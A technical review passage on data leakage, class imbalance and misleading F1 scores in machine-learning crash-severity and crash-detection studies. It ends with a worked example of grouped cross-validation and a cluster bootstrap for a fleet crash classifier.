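The balanced sample gives a higher F1 for fatal crashes, while the random sample gives a higher weighted F1. The researchers decline to rank the two models because both the training data and the test data changed. The balanced training set had 2,302 fatal crashes instead of 69, which probably helped the model recognise them. But the share of fatal crashes in the test set also rose from 0.3% to 20%, which raises F1 even if the model stays the same. To separate the two effects, the researchers suggest scoring every model on the same test set with the natural mix of crashes, and perhaps also on a balanced one.

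We can roughly estimate the balanced model's F1 for fatal crashes on the state's actual mix. If its precision and recall were both 65.9% on the balanced test set, then for every 100 fatal crashes in that set, it would mislabel about 34 of the 400 other crashes as fatal. If these errors were spread evenly over the other four classes, F1 on the actual mix would be about 0.07. If they were all serious-injury crashes, which are only about four times as common as fatal ones, F1 would be about 0.43. A confusion matrix would show which figure is closer.

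The 17.4% is very uncertain, as the researchers warn. A model that found two of the ten fatal crashes and raised 11 false alarms, for example, would have that F1. With the same number of false alarms, finding three would raise F1 to 25%, and finding only one would lower it to 9%. A third sample, which took up to 210 crashes from each county, had 22 fatal crashes in its test set and a fatal F1 of 26.7%, but the difference from 17.4% could easily be due to chance.

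The weighted F1 of 81.8% on the random test set is only about 13 points higher than a model would get by predicting no apparent injury for every crash. About 79% of the crashes in that set caused no apparent injury, so such a model would have a weighted F1 of 69%. On the balanced test set, its weighted F1 would be 7%.

The researchers also trained models on each whole sample and scored them on the same crashes. With the random sample, F1 for fatal crashes was 98.5% when scored this way but 17.4% on unseen crashes. For crashes without injury, it was 94.4% and 92.4%. These figures come from separate training runs, so the differences aren't exact, but the model had evidently memorised nearly all of its 99 fatal crashes. Leakage between training and test data could therefore inflate F1 far more for the rare class than for the common one.

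### Keeping 2% of the non-accidents

Tennessee's records contain only crashes. Studies that predict whether a crash will happen also need examples of non-crashes, and researchers choose how many to include.

Moosavi, Samavatian and colleagues (2019), in *Accident Risk Prediction based on Heterogeneous Sparse Data*, predicted whether at least one accident would happen in a given 5 km square of a city during the next 15 minutes. They used 12 weeks of data from each of six American cities. Most squares have no accident in most quarter-hours, so they kept about 2% of the accident-free samples, chosen at random. They trained on the first ten weeks and tested on the last two, apparently after thinning both sets this way.

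Each accident-free sample that Moosavi and colleagues kept stands for about 50, so counting every false positive 50 times gives F1 for the real mix. They don't report the number of false positives, but it can be worked out from the class counts and their F1 scores for both classes, if the test weeks had the same share of accidents as the whole period. The table compares their neural network with logistic regression, a much simpler model.

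| City | Accident share, thinned | Accident share, original (estimated) | Reported F1, network | Reported F1, logistic regression | Recalculated F1, network | Recalculated F1, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 18% | 0.4% | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 16% | 0.4% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Charlotte | 21% | 0.5% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Dallas | 11% | 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
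| Houston | 12% | 0.3% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles | 22% | 0.5% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The recalculated scores are less than a sixth of the reported ones, and the ranking changes. The network has the higher reported F1 in all six cities, but with a realistic accident share, logistic regression scores higher in at least four. (In Dallas and Houston, the gap is too small to determine the order from the rounded published scores.) When accidents are rare, F1 mostly favors the model with the lower false positive rate. In Atlanta, for example, the network finds about 86% of the accidents and flags 17% of the accident-free samples, while logistic regression finds 49% and flags 7%.

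The recalculated scores don't prove that logistic regression is the better model. Moosavi and colleagues argue that missing an accident is worse than raising a false alarm, which favours the network. Both models used thresholds suited to the thinned data, and higher thresholds would improve both scores. Even without that change, the network's scores are about three to seven times what flagging everything would give.

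Thinning the test data does little harm if the researchers choose the samples at random, as Moosavi and colleagues did, and report the fraction kept, because readers can then correct for the thinning. The practice was evidently common at the time, since Moosavi and colleagues note that an earlier study used an even higher ratio of accidents to non-accidents, 33%.

The split by time suits the model's intended use, predicting accidents in the same squares in later weeks. One part of the model learns a separate description of each square, which is legitimate here but would be a shortcut if the aim were to predict accidents in a new city.

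### Pairing each event with normal driving

*ScVLM* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that writes descriptions of driving videos. One step classifies a five-second clip as a crash, a tire strike, a near-crash or normal driving. The researchers took 1,063 crashes, 774 tire strikes and 6,782 near-crashes from SHRP 2, a large naturalistic driving study. They matched each event with a clip of normal driving from earlier in the same trip, which gave 8,497 normal clips. The best of five networks had a macro F1 of 0.797 and an accuracy of 91.7%.

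Matching removes some shortcuts. The normal clip has the same driver and car as the event, and usually similar weather and light, so a model can't separate the classes by recognising any of these. With a random sample of normal driving, a model could score well by detecting rain, for example, if crashes happened more often in rain.

Shi, Zeng and colleagues split the clips at random in a ratio of 7:2:1 and don't mention keeping the two clips of a trip together. If they weren't kept together, about 70% of the test clips would have their partner in the training set. A model that recognised the trip and copied the partner's label would get the test clip wrong, because the two clips have different labels. Drivers with several events could still cause some leakage, since a driver who often brakes late behind other cars may supply several similar near-crashes.

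The class balance is a bigger obstacle to interpreting the score. Half the clips show a dangerous event, and the normal clips all come from trips in which one was about to happen. Such trips probably involve more traffic than average. A detector that processed a continuous recording in five-second clips would make 720 decisions an hour, so if it classified 1% of normal clips as crashes, it would raise about seven false alarms an hour. Macro F1 on matched clips can't show whether the rate in real driving would be higher or lower.

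Pairing also makes recalculation less reliable than it is for the city data, because the matched clips are not a random sample of driving and a single weight cannot correct for that. Moosavi and colleagues removed non-accidents at random, so the ones they kept are representative.

### Several records from one crash

When each vehicle or person in a crash has its own record, a random split can put records from the same crash in both the training and test sets.

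*Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection* (Castellani, Papadovasilakis and colleagues, 2025) uses police reports of 1,444,011 crashes in Ohio involving 2,280,538 vehicles. Each record describes one vehicle, and the model predicts whether anyone in it was killed or seriously hurt. Records from the same crash share the location, time and weather. They overlap even more because Castellani and colleagues used the crash number to add the type, model and age of the other vehicles to each record.

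The researchers drew four training subsets of about 55,000 vehicles by stratified random sampling, combined them to train the final model, and tested it on the remaining two million or so vehicles. They don't describe using the crash number to keep vehicles from the same crash together. The area under the ROC curve was 85.6% on the training data and 84.9% on the test data.

The inflation is probably very small, however. The training data contain only about a tenth of all vehicles, so for a test vehicle from a two-car collision, there is roughly a 10% chance that the other car is in the training set. The final model is also a form of logistic regression with 17 selected features, which has little capacity to memorise 220,000 vehicles. The same flaw in the split could matter a good deal with a more flexible model trained on 80% of the data.

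Leakage could occur much more easily in *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives*. The researchers classified the injuries of about 32,000 people hurt in Kentucky crashes as fatal, major, minor or possible. Their models used coded crash data and the police officer's written account. They split the records into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets with the same mix of severities. They created synthetic records only in the training data, which avoids one kind of leak, but their description of the split doesn't mention keeping people from the same crash in the same set.

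Two people hurt in the same crash would presumably have the same police narrative, and that text is nearly unique to the crash. If the researchers did split the records at random, anyone else hurt in a person's crash would have a 70% chance of being in the training set. Most of the best models used boosted decision trees, which are flexible enough to use this overlap. The effect depends on how many of the crashes injured more than one person. That number is probably not small, since more than a quarter of the people in the dataset were passengers.

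On rural roads, the best model had a surprisingly high F1 of 0.85 for deaths but only 0.45 for major injuries. Shared narratives could contribute to this, but the officer may also have written that someone died, in which case the model only has to find the word. One could test the first explanation by keeping everyone from each crash on the same side of the split, and the second by removing any mention of the outcome from the text. The Tennessee researchers recommend a similar check of their own descriptions.

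Another problem in the Kentucky study is small test sets, because the researchers also trained separate models for different types of road. The test set for one type of urban road had only one death. The F1 for deaths was 0.67 with one method of turning the text into numbers and 1.00 with another, because the first method produced one false alarm. That false alarm accounts for 0.08 of the 0.09 difference in macro F1 between the two methods.

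Researchers can avoid splitting records of the same crash between the training and test sets by having only one record per crash. The Tennessee researchers combined the data on all vehicles and people in a crash into one description. Anowar, in *Predicting Injury Severity in Vehicle-Non-Motorist Crashes*, used 12,563 Florida crashes that each involved one motor vehicle and one pedestrian or cyclist. A random split of such data can still put crashes from the same junction in both sets.

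Duplicate reports can undo this. Moosavi and colleagues collected accidents from two traffic services and treated two reports as the same accident if they were less than 250 metres and 10 minutes apart. They found about 24,600 duplicates, or 1% of the data. They chose strict limits so that few duplicates would remain, but two reports of one accident would still count as separate accidents if they were more than 10 minutes apart.

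The next table compares these studies' scores for the most severe class. The F1 for Florida is calculated from the precision and recall of a random forest that separates severe injuries from all others.

| Study | One record is | Records of one crash kept together | Most severe class, share of test set | F1 for that class | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, random sample | A crash | Yes | Fatal, 0.3% | 0.17 | 0.82 |
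| Tennessee, balanced sample | A crash | Yes | Fatal, 20% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Kentucky, rural roads | A person | Not stated | Fatal, 4.8% | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Florida | A crash | Yes | Severe, about 16.5% | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The two models with the highest weighted F1 scores have the lowest F1 scores for the most severe class. In Florida, a model that never predicted a severe injury would have a weighted F1 of about 0.76.

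The Kentucky score is the highest in the table, although the share of deaths is fairly low. It is also the only score for which people from the same crash could be in both the training and the test data. But Kentucky is the only one of the three studies that used text written by police officers, and its dataset leaves out people who weren't hurt. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show how much a grouped split would lower the score, but it is a reason to rerun the study with one.

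### What reviews of crash prediction count

In *Advances, challenges, and future research needs in machine learning-based crash prediction models*, Ali, Hussain and Haque (2024) review models that predict the occurrence, frequency and severity of crashes. One of the main gaps they identify is that researchers choose non-crash events improperly when predicting occurrence. They also find that severity studies define their classes inconsistently. This makes F1 hard to compare between studies even when the data are similar, because merging serious injuries with deaths changes both the share of positives and the difficulty of the task.

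Anowar cites this review for the finding that over 70% of published severity studies do not explicitly deal with class imbalance. This figure reflects how researchers train their models more than how they test them, so it is not the share of studies with inflated scores. If researchers train and test on the natural mix of crashes, they have done nothing to deal with imbalance, but the resulting F1 is valid, though the model may miss most of the severe crashes. Balancing the whole dataset before splitting it does deal with imbalance explicitly, but it makes the score meaningless.

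Anowar also reports, from earlier reviews, that crash studies have used at least 23 different ratios of training to test data, favour accuracy over scores for each class, and almost never check whether predicted probabilities are calibrated. The variety of ratios makes studies harder to compare, but the choice of a ratio such as 70:30 or 80:20 has little to do with leakage. Leakage depends on whether records of the same crash, driver or trip can appear in both sets, which a count of ratios doesn't show.

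The reliance on accuracy is more informative, because it suggests that many published scores mainly reflect the most common class, as weighted F1 does in Tennessee and Florida. Such scores can be high even without leakage or artificial balancing.

### Leakage in one carmaker's projects

Practitioners can report mistakes that never reach a publication. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* reports interviews with ten people at one carmaker who worked on systems that monitor the road or the inside of the car. The six who built the models or prepared the data had all come across leakage in their own work, while the two system designers and two verification engineers had not.

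Most of the six traced the leak to how they had split the data. One engineer described recordings of the same place from opposite directions. The images looked different but showed the same scene, so a check for identical images would have missed them. Another participant had leaked data on purpose in a pilot study because they had too little data, and the company never released that model. A verification engineer attributed the leak to repeated splitting, which eventually left no untouched test set.

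According to the participants, the company's teams found the leaks during feasibility studies or pilots, long before a product reached customers. They often noticed a leak because a score seemed too good, for instance on situations with little training data. Some teams also compare images automatically or use GPS positions to group recordings from the same area. They rely more on experience than on a formal procedure.

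The interviewers asked whether leakage had ever happened, and all six participants said it had. Their answers don't show that most of their projects had leakage, and some of the examples came from university or private projects. The researchers chose the participants for their roles at a single company and don't claim that the sample is representative. The participants worked mainly with images, whereas many crash classifiers use acceleration data or police records.

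People can only report the leaks that they noticed. A suspiciously high score gives away a severe leak, but one that raises F1 from 0.70 to 0.75 looks like ordinary progress. A company may still discover it when the system performs worse on the road. The developers of a published crash model often have no such second test, because nobody deploys the model. Undetected leakage could therefore be more common in research than in industry, although the interviews provide no direct evidence of this. (One participant, a data architect, did report seeing leakage in many research papers.)

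Surveys of other fields found sample-level splits in nearly half the clinical studies that Saeb and colleagues reviewed, and resampling before the split in over a third of SMOTE applications. The same mistakes are therefore likely to be fairly common in crash research, but we can't infer their rate from these figures because many severity studies have one record per crash, so little can leak between training and test sets, while studies of simulator recordings may have hundreds of windows per driver. A count of faulty splits also doesn't show how much the scores would change if the splits were corrected. In the Ohio study, they would probably barely change.

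Errors in crash studies are hard to count because information is missing. The Ohio, Kentucky and *ScVLM* researchers may have kept related records together without mentioning it. A proper estimate would require a random sample of crash studies. Someone would have to establish what a record represents in each study, which records share a source, and how the share of crashes in the test set compares with that on the road. Where the data are available, they could then repeat the evaluation with a grouped split. The Ohio dataset would be an easy place to start because it is public and includes the crash numbers.

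## A worked evaluation of one crash classifier

Suppose a fleet's vehicles save a short recording after every hard jolt or sudden stop. In one month they save 1,000 recordings, and reviewers find that ten show a crash. The operator wants a classifier to find the crashes in future months. An analyst keeps the ten crash recordings and a random 90 of the other 990, and cuts each into 20 windows. The resulting dataset has 100 scenarios, one per recording, and 2,000 windows. Crashes make up 10% of its scenarios, compared with 1% of the fleet's recordings.

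### Four scores for one classifier

| Split | Crash share | TP | FN | FP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-level | 50% | 180 | 20 | 4 | 360/384 = 0.94 |
| Sample-level | 10% | 180 | 20 | 36 | 360/416 = 0.87 |
| Grouped | 10% | 120 | 80 | 180 | 240/500 = 0.48 |
| Grouped | 1% | 120 | 80 | 1,980 | 240/2,300 = 0.10 |

With a sample-level split, the classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, so it flags 180 of the 200 crash windows and 36 of the 1,800 others. To balance the test set, the analyst keeps one in nine non-crash windows, which leaves about four false positives. With a grouped split, recall falls to 0.60 and the false positive rate rises to 0.10. The last row counts each false positive 11 times because each of the 90 non-crash recordings represents 11 from the full month. The weight formula gives the same number, 0.1 × 0.99/(0.01 × 0.9) = 11.

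The balanced test set also hides much of the leakage's effect on F1. Switching to a grouped split would lower F1 from 0.94 to 0.71 at a crash share of 50%, but it lowers F1 from 0.46 to 0.10 at 1%. An analyst who corrected the crash share and kept the sample-level split would expect about two false positives per detected crash window, but the operator would get 16 or 17.

### Steps 1 and 2: state the question and choose the group

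The operator wants to know how well the classifier will find crashes in recordings from new drivers when 1% of recordings show a crash. The analyst writes this question down first and uses it to decide how to split the data and what crash share to use before seeing any score.

The right split depends on the question, so if the operator also wants to sell the classifier to other fleets, the analyst has to hold out whole fleets for testing. Baygin and colleagues advise against averaging results that answer different questions. In their constructed example from medical imaging, accuracy is 93.0% when the training data include all three hospitals. When each hospital is held out in turn, accuracy is 89%, 80% and 61%.

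When groups are nested, Baygin and colleagues recommend splitting at the level that will be new in deployment and keeping everything below it together. If the 100 recordings came from 40 drivers, the group would be the driver. Here each driver supplied one recording, each from a different place, so the scenario can be the group.

Groups can also overlap without nesting. If two drivers crashed at the same junction, keeping all recordings from each driver and each junction in one fold means putting both drivers in the same fold. A chain of such overlaps can join most of a dataset into a single group. The analyst can instead hold out some drivers and drop any training recordings made at the same junctions as the test recordings.

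### Step 3: assign groups to folds

To make a stratified grouped split, the analyst can use scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold*, a function that places one group at a time and never moves it again. The source code of scikit-learn shows the procedure:

1. Count the crash and non-crash windows in each scenario.
2. Sort the scenarios by the standard deviation of these two counts, largest first. Large scenarios with only one class therefore come early.
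3. Try the next scenario in every fold. For each trial, calculate what fraction of all crash windows each fold would hold, and take the standard deviation of these fractions. Do the same for non-crash windows and average the two results.
4. Put the scenario in the fold with the lowest average. If folds tie, choose the one with the fewest windows so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every scenario has a fold.

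Suppose four of the five folds already hold one crash scenario each, and each scenario contains 10% of the crash windows. Putting the fifth crash scenario in the empty fold makes the folds' fractions equal, so their standard deviation is zero. Putting it in any other fold gives a standard deviation of 0.063. The algorithm therefore puts it in the empty fold. When all the scenarios have been assigned, each fold has two crash scenarios and 18 others.

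When scenarios differ in length, the algorithm can split the crash windows less evenly than possible. Suppose five crash scenarios have 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 windows, and the analyst wants two folds. The algorithm gives the folds 17 and 13 crash windows, although 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4 would give each 15. It also balances windows rather than crashes, so one long crash can count as much as several short ones. The function checks only the number of crash windows, so if all 200 came from just three recordings, two of the five folds would contain no crash and it would give no warning. The analyst should count the crash scenarios in each fold before training anything.

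### Step 4: oversample and tune inside the training folds

Each outer training set contains 80 scenarios, including eight crashes. To choose the model's settings, the analyst divides these 80 into four inner folds, each with 20 scenarios, including two crashes. For every candidate setting, the analyst trains on three inner folds and validates on the fourth. The three training folds contain 120 crash windows and 1,080 others, so the analyst adds 960 synthetic crash windows to balance them but leaves the validation fold unchanged.

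After choosing a setting, the analyst retrains on all 80 scenarios, oversampled in the same way, and labels the outer test fold once. Scaling, feature selection and the choice of threshold follow the same rule. With 12 candidate settings, the analyst trains 5 × (4 × 12 + 1) = 245 models.

The inner folds also need to be grouped. Baygin and colleagues point out that tuning on a sample-level inner split can select settings that benefit from leakage, even when the outer split has none.

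Without the inner loop, the analyst would have to pick the setting that scored best on the test folds. This practice probably contributed to the truck study's optimistic cross-validation results. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if 50 models each have a true accuracy of 86% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score 91.2% on average on a test set of 200 cases.

The inner loop should also compare settings by F1 at the fleet's crash share, because that share can change which setting ranks first. A stricter threshold, with a recall of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.01, would lower F1 from the table's 0.48 to 0.43 at a crash share of 10% but raise it from 0.10 to 0.26 at 1%.

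The five outer folds may select different settings, so their combined score describes the whole procedure, including the tuning. For deployment, the analyst runs the same selection on all 100 scenarios and trains one final model. That model has no test score of its own, so the combined score from the outer folds is the best estimate of how well it will perform.

### Steps 5 and 6: pool the counts and recalculate

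The counts in the third row of the table are the total errors across all five test folds, so the 0.48 is a pooled F1. The weight of 11 then adjusts this F1 to the fleet's crash share, which is valid because the analyst chose the 90 non-crash recordings at random.

The operator may not know the future crash share exactly, so it makes sense to give F1 for several possible shares. With the same recall and false positive rate, F1 is 0.06 at a crash share of 0.5%, 0.10 at 1% and 0.18 at 2%.

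### Step 7: resample whole scenarios

The spread of scores between folds is a poor guide to the uncertainty because the folds share most of their training data and, according to scikit-learn's documentation, stratification can artificially shrink the spread. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups, is a better method. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) presents it as the natural method to pair with grouped cross-validation, since both treat the patient as the unit across which results must generalise.

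Suppose the classifier flagged 20, 20, 19, 18, 16, 12, 9, 4, 2 and 0 of the 20 windows in the ten crashes. Its 180 false positives came from 27 of the other 90 recordings, with ten in each of nine recordings and five in each of 18. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw ten crash scenarios from the ten at random, with replacement, and 90 of the others in the same way.
2. Keep all the windows of every scenario drawn, as often as it was drawn, and calculate F1 from the total counts.
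3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

The interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.6 for the F1 of 0.48, and roughly 0.06 to 0.16 for the F1 of 0.10 at a crash share of 1%. Resampling single windows would narrow the first interval to about 0.43 to 0.53, because it ignores how alike the windows of one crash are (the design effect). Drawing crashes and non-crashes separately keeps the crash share at 10% in every draw. If the analyst drew from all 100 scenarios together, the share would mostly vary between 4% and 16%.

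*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws groups and then draws samples within each group. The second draw is hard to justify for overlapping windows because it treats neighbouring windows as independent.

Both versions fail when the classifier makes no errors. If it had flagged every window of all ten crashes, every draw would give a recall of 100% and the interval would have no width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes adding an artificial group to the data before resampling to make the intervals more stable in small samples. The analyst could also treat the ten crashes as ten independent trials, which gives an exact binomial interval of 69% to 100%.

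Even the cluster bootstrap interval is probably too narrow here, because it treats the five trained models as fixed. Another month's recordings would have produced different models as well as different test cases. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) also warns that intervals from only five groups can be narrow merely because the groups happen to resemble each other.

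### Step 8: count events at a stated false-alarm rate

The operator's reviewers watch whole recordings rather than individual windows. If one flagged window is enough to flag a recording, the classifier catches nine of the ten crashes, but it also flags 27 of the 90 other recordings. At that rate, a month with 990 non-crash recordings would produce 297 false alarms. If the reviewers have time to watch only 20 recordings that month, they can't check most of the flagged ones.

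A stricter rule might flag a recording only if at least 11 of its 20 windows are positive. Under that rule, the classifier catches six of the ten crashes and raises no false alarms. The analyst has to choose this threshold in the inner loop, because choosing it after seeing these results would mean tuning on the test data.

The classifier raised no false alarms in 90 non-crash recordings, but it could still raise 20 or more a month. The exact 95% interval for its false alarm rate runs from 0% to 4%, or up to 40 a month. The easiest remedy is to test on the 900 recordings that the analyst left out, using models that weren't trained on the same drivers. If nine of all 990 non-crash recordings caused a false alarm, the interval would be about 4 to 17 a month. Only testing on more crashes would narrow the interval for recall, which is 26% to 88% with six of ten crashes detected. With 36 of 60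 detected, it would be 47% to 72%.

### What to report

Baygin and colleagues give a 14-item checklist for reporting a validation. One of their warning signs is "10-fold CV" with no independent unit named. The next table adapts the main items to this classifier and adds the event-level result, which their checklist lacks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | New recordings from new drivers, 1% of them crashes |
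| Data | 2,000 windows from 100 scenarios, ten of them crashes; one scenario per driver |
| Selection | All ten crashes and a random 90 of 990 other recordings |
| Split | Five stratified grouped folds, two crashes in each |
| Tuning | 12 settings, four inner grouped folds, oversampling of training data only |
| Pooled counts | TP 120, FN 80, FP 180, TN 1,620 |
| F1 | 0.48 at 10%; 0.10 at 1% (interval about 0.06 to 0.16) |
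| Events, at least 11 windows flagged | 6 of 10 crashes (26% to 88%); 0 false alarms in 90 recordings (0 to 40 a month) |

Baygin and colleagues also recommend saving each sample's fold and every held-out prediction. A reader could use these and the scenario numbers to check the split, recalculate F1 for a different share of crashes, or group the errors by driver.

### When there are only ten crashes

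Ten crashes can form five pairs in 945 ways, and a single set of folds uses one of them. The pairing can affect F1 because, if two crashes are alike, the classifier may detect either one when the other is in the training data but miss both when they share a test fold. The analyst can repeat the whole procedure with, say, 20 random assignments and report the median and range of the pooled F1. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, with 20 positives among 120 cases, F1 ranged from 0.54 to 0.70 over 20 repetitions of stratified five-fold cross-validation.

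Repeating cross-validation averages out the effect of chance on the pairing, but every repeat uses the same ten crashes. The analyst therefore has to keep all repeated predictions for a scenario together when calculating an interval. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) does this by resampling its 3,434 people, each with three predictions, rather than the 10,302 individual predictions.

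Repeating cross-validation can also make a small difference between two models look certain. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 50 comparisons from repeated ten-fold cross-validation, where one model scores 0.025 higher on average. An ordinary t-test gives p = 0.00006, but correcting for the overlap between training sets raises p to 0.09.

Scikit-learn's stratified grouped function shuffles only groups whose two class counts have the same standard deviation. Every scenario in this dataset meets that condition, but if all the scenarios had different lengths, a new random seed could return the same folds. Shuffling the crash and non-crash scenarios separately and assigning them to the folds in turn avoids this problem, but makes the folds' window counts less equal.

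Another option is to leave out one scenario at a time. Each model would train on at least nine crashes instead of eight, but the tuning described above would require training 4,900 models instead of 245. The extra training may not make the estimate steadier. Baygin and colleagues simulated 100 small studies of 80 independent cases and compared leaving out one case with ten-fold cross-validation. For an unpruned decision tree, accuracy varied more between studies when they left out one case (a standard deviation of 8.8 points, against 7.5). For a stable linear model, it varied slightly less (5.5 against 6.0).

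Leaving out one scenario at a time also changes the crash share of the training data, which is 9/99 when the test scenario is a crash and 10/99 when it isn't. A model that learned only this share would score every crash lower than every non-crash, so its pooled ROC area would be 0 instead of 0.5. Ten stratified grouped folds, each with one crash and nine non-crash scenarios, avoid this problem. Each model still trains on nine crashes, and each crash still gets a separate result. This requires training 490 models.

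The analyst can also list the ten crashes, with the type and the number of flagged windows for each, instead of giving a single score. The classifier flagged more than half the windows in six crashes and at most a fifth in three. If those three were all side impacts, a recall of 0.60 would describe neither the side impacts nor the other crashes. The operator would learn more from the list. With so few crashes, it seems the most honest choice for deciding on deployment, although it makes comparison with other classifiers harder.

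### What no split can repair

A type of crash that makes up 10% of all crashes has a 35% chance of being absent from a random sample of ten. If it is absent, cross-validation can't estimate recall for it, but the analyst can still calculate how much it might affect overall recall. If 20% of future crashes belong to types missing from the data, and recall is 0.60 on the rest, overall recall could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.68. This assumes that the 0.60 is right, and ten crashes are too few to establish that. Crashes too gentle to trigger the sensor are also missing from both the training and test data, because the vehicles never saved recordings of them.

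Cross-validation doesn't reveal wrong labels either. If the reviewers consistently mistook slow collisions for potholes, the classifier would learn the same mistake, and its wrong predictions would count as correct in every fold.

A grouped split also can't reveal that a feature gives away the label, as the assistance flags do in *BATON*. Korkmaz (2026) demonstrates this in *bioLeak*, using software for finding leakage and an artificial dataset of 40 people with three measurements each. With a grouped split, a model had a ROC area of 0.54, close to guessing. Korkmaz then added each person's share of positive labels as a feature, and the ROC area rose to 0.92 with the same split.

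Baygin and colleagues note a further risk with pretrained models, whose pretraining data may already contain test samples or near-duplicates. If a video network had been pretrained on public dashcam clips that included one of the ten crashes, no way of splitting the fleet's own recordings would remove the overlap.

Testing the classifier on the following months' recordings can reveal some of these problems, provided that the analyst freezes the model and threshold first. Reviewers would need to watch a random sample of the unflagged recordings as well as the flagged ones, because otherwise they would not find the crashes that the classifier missed.
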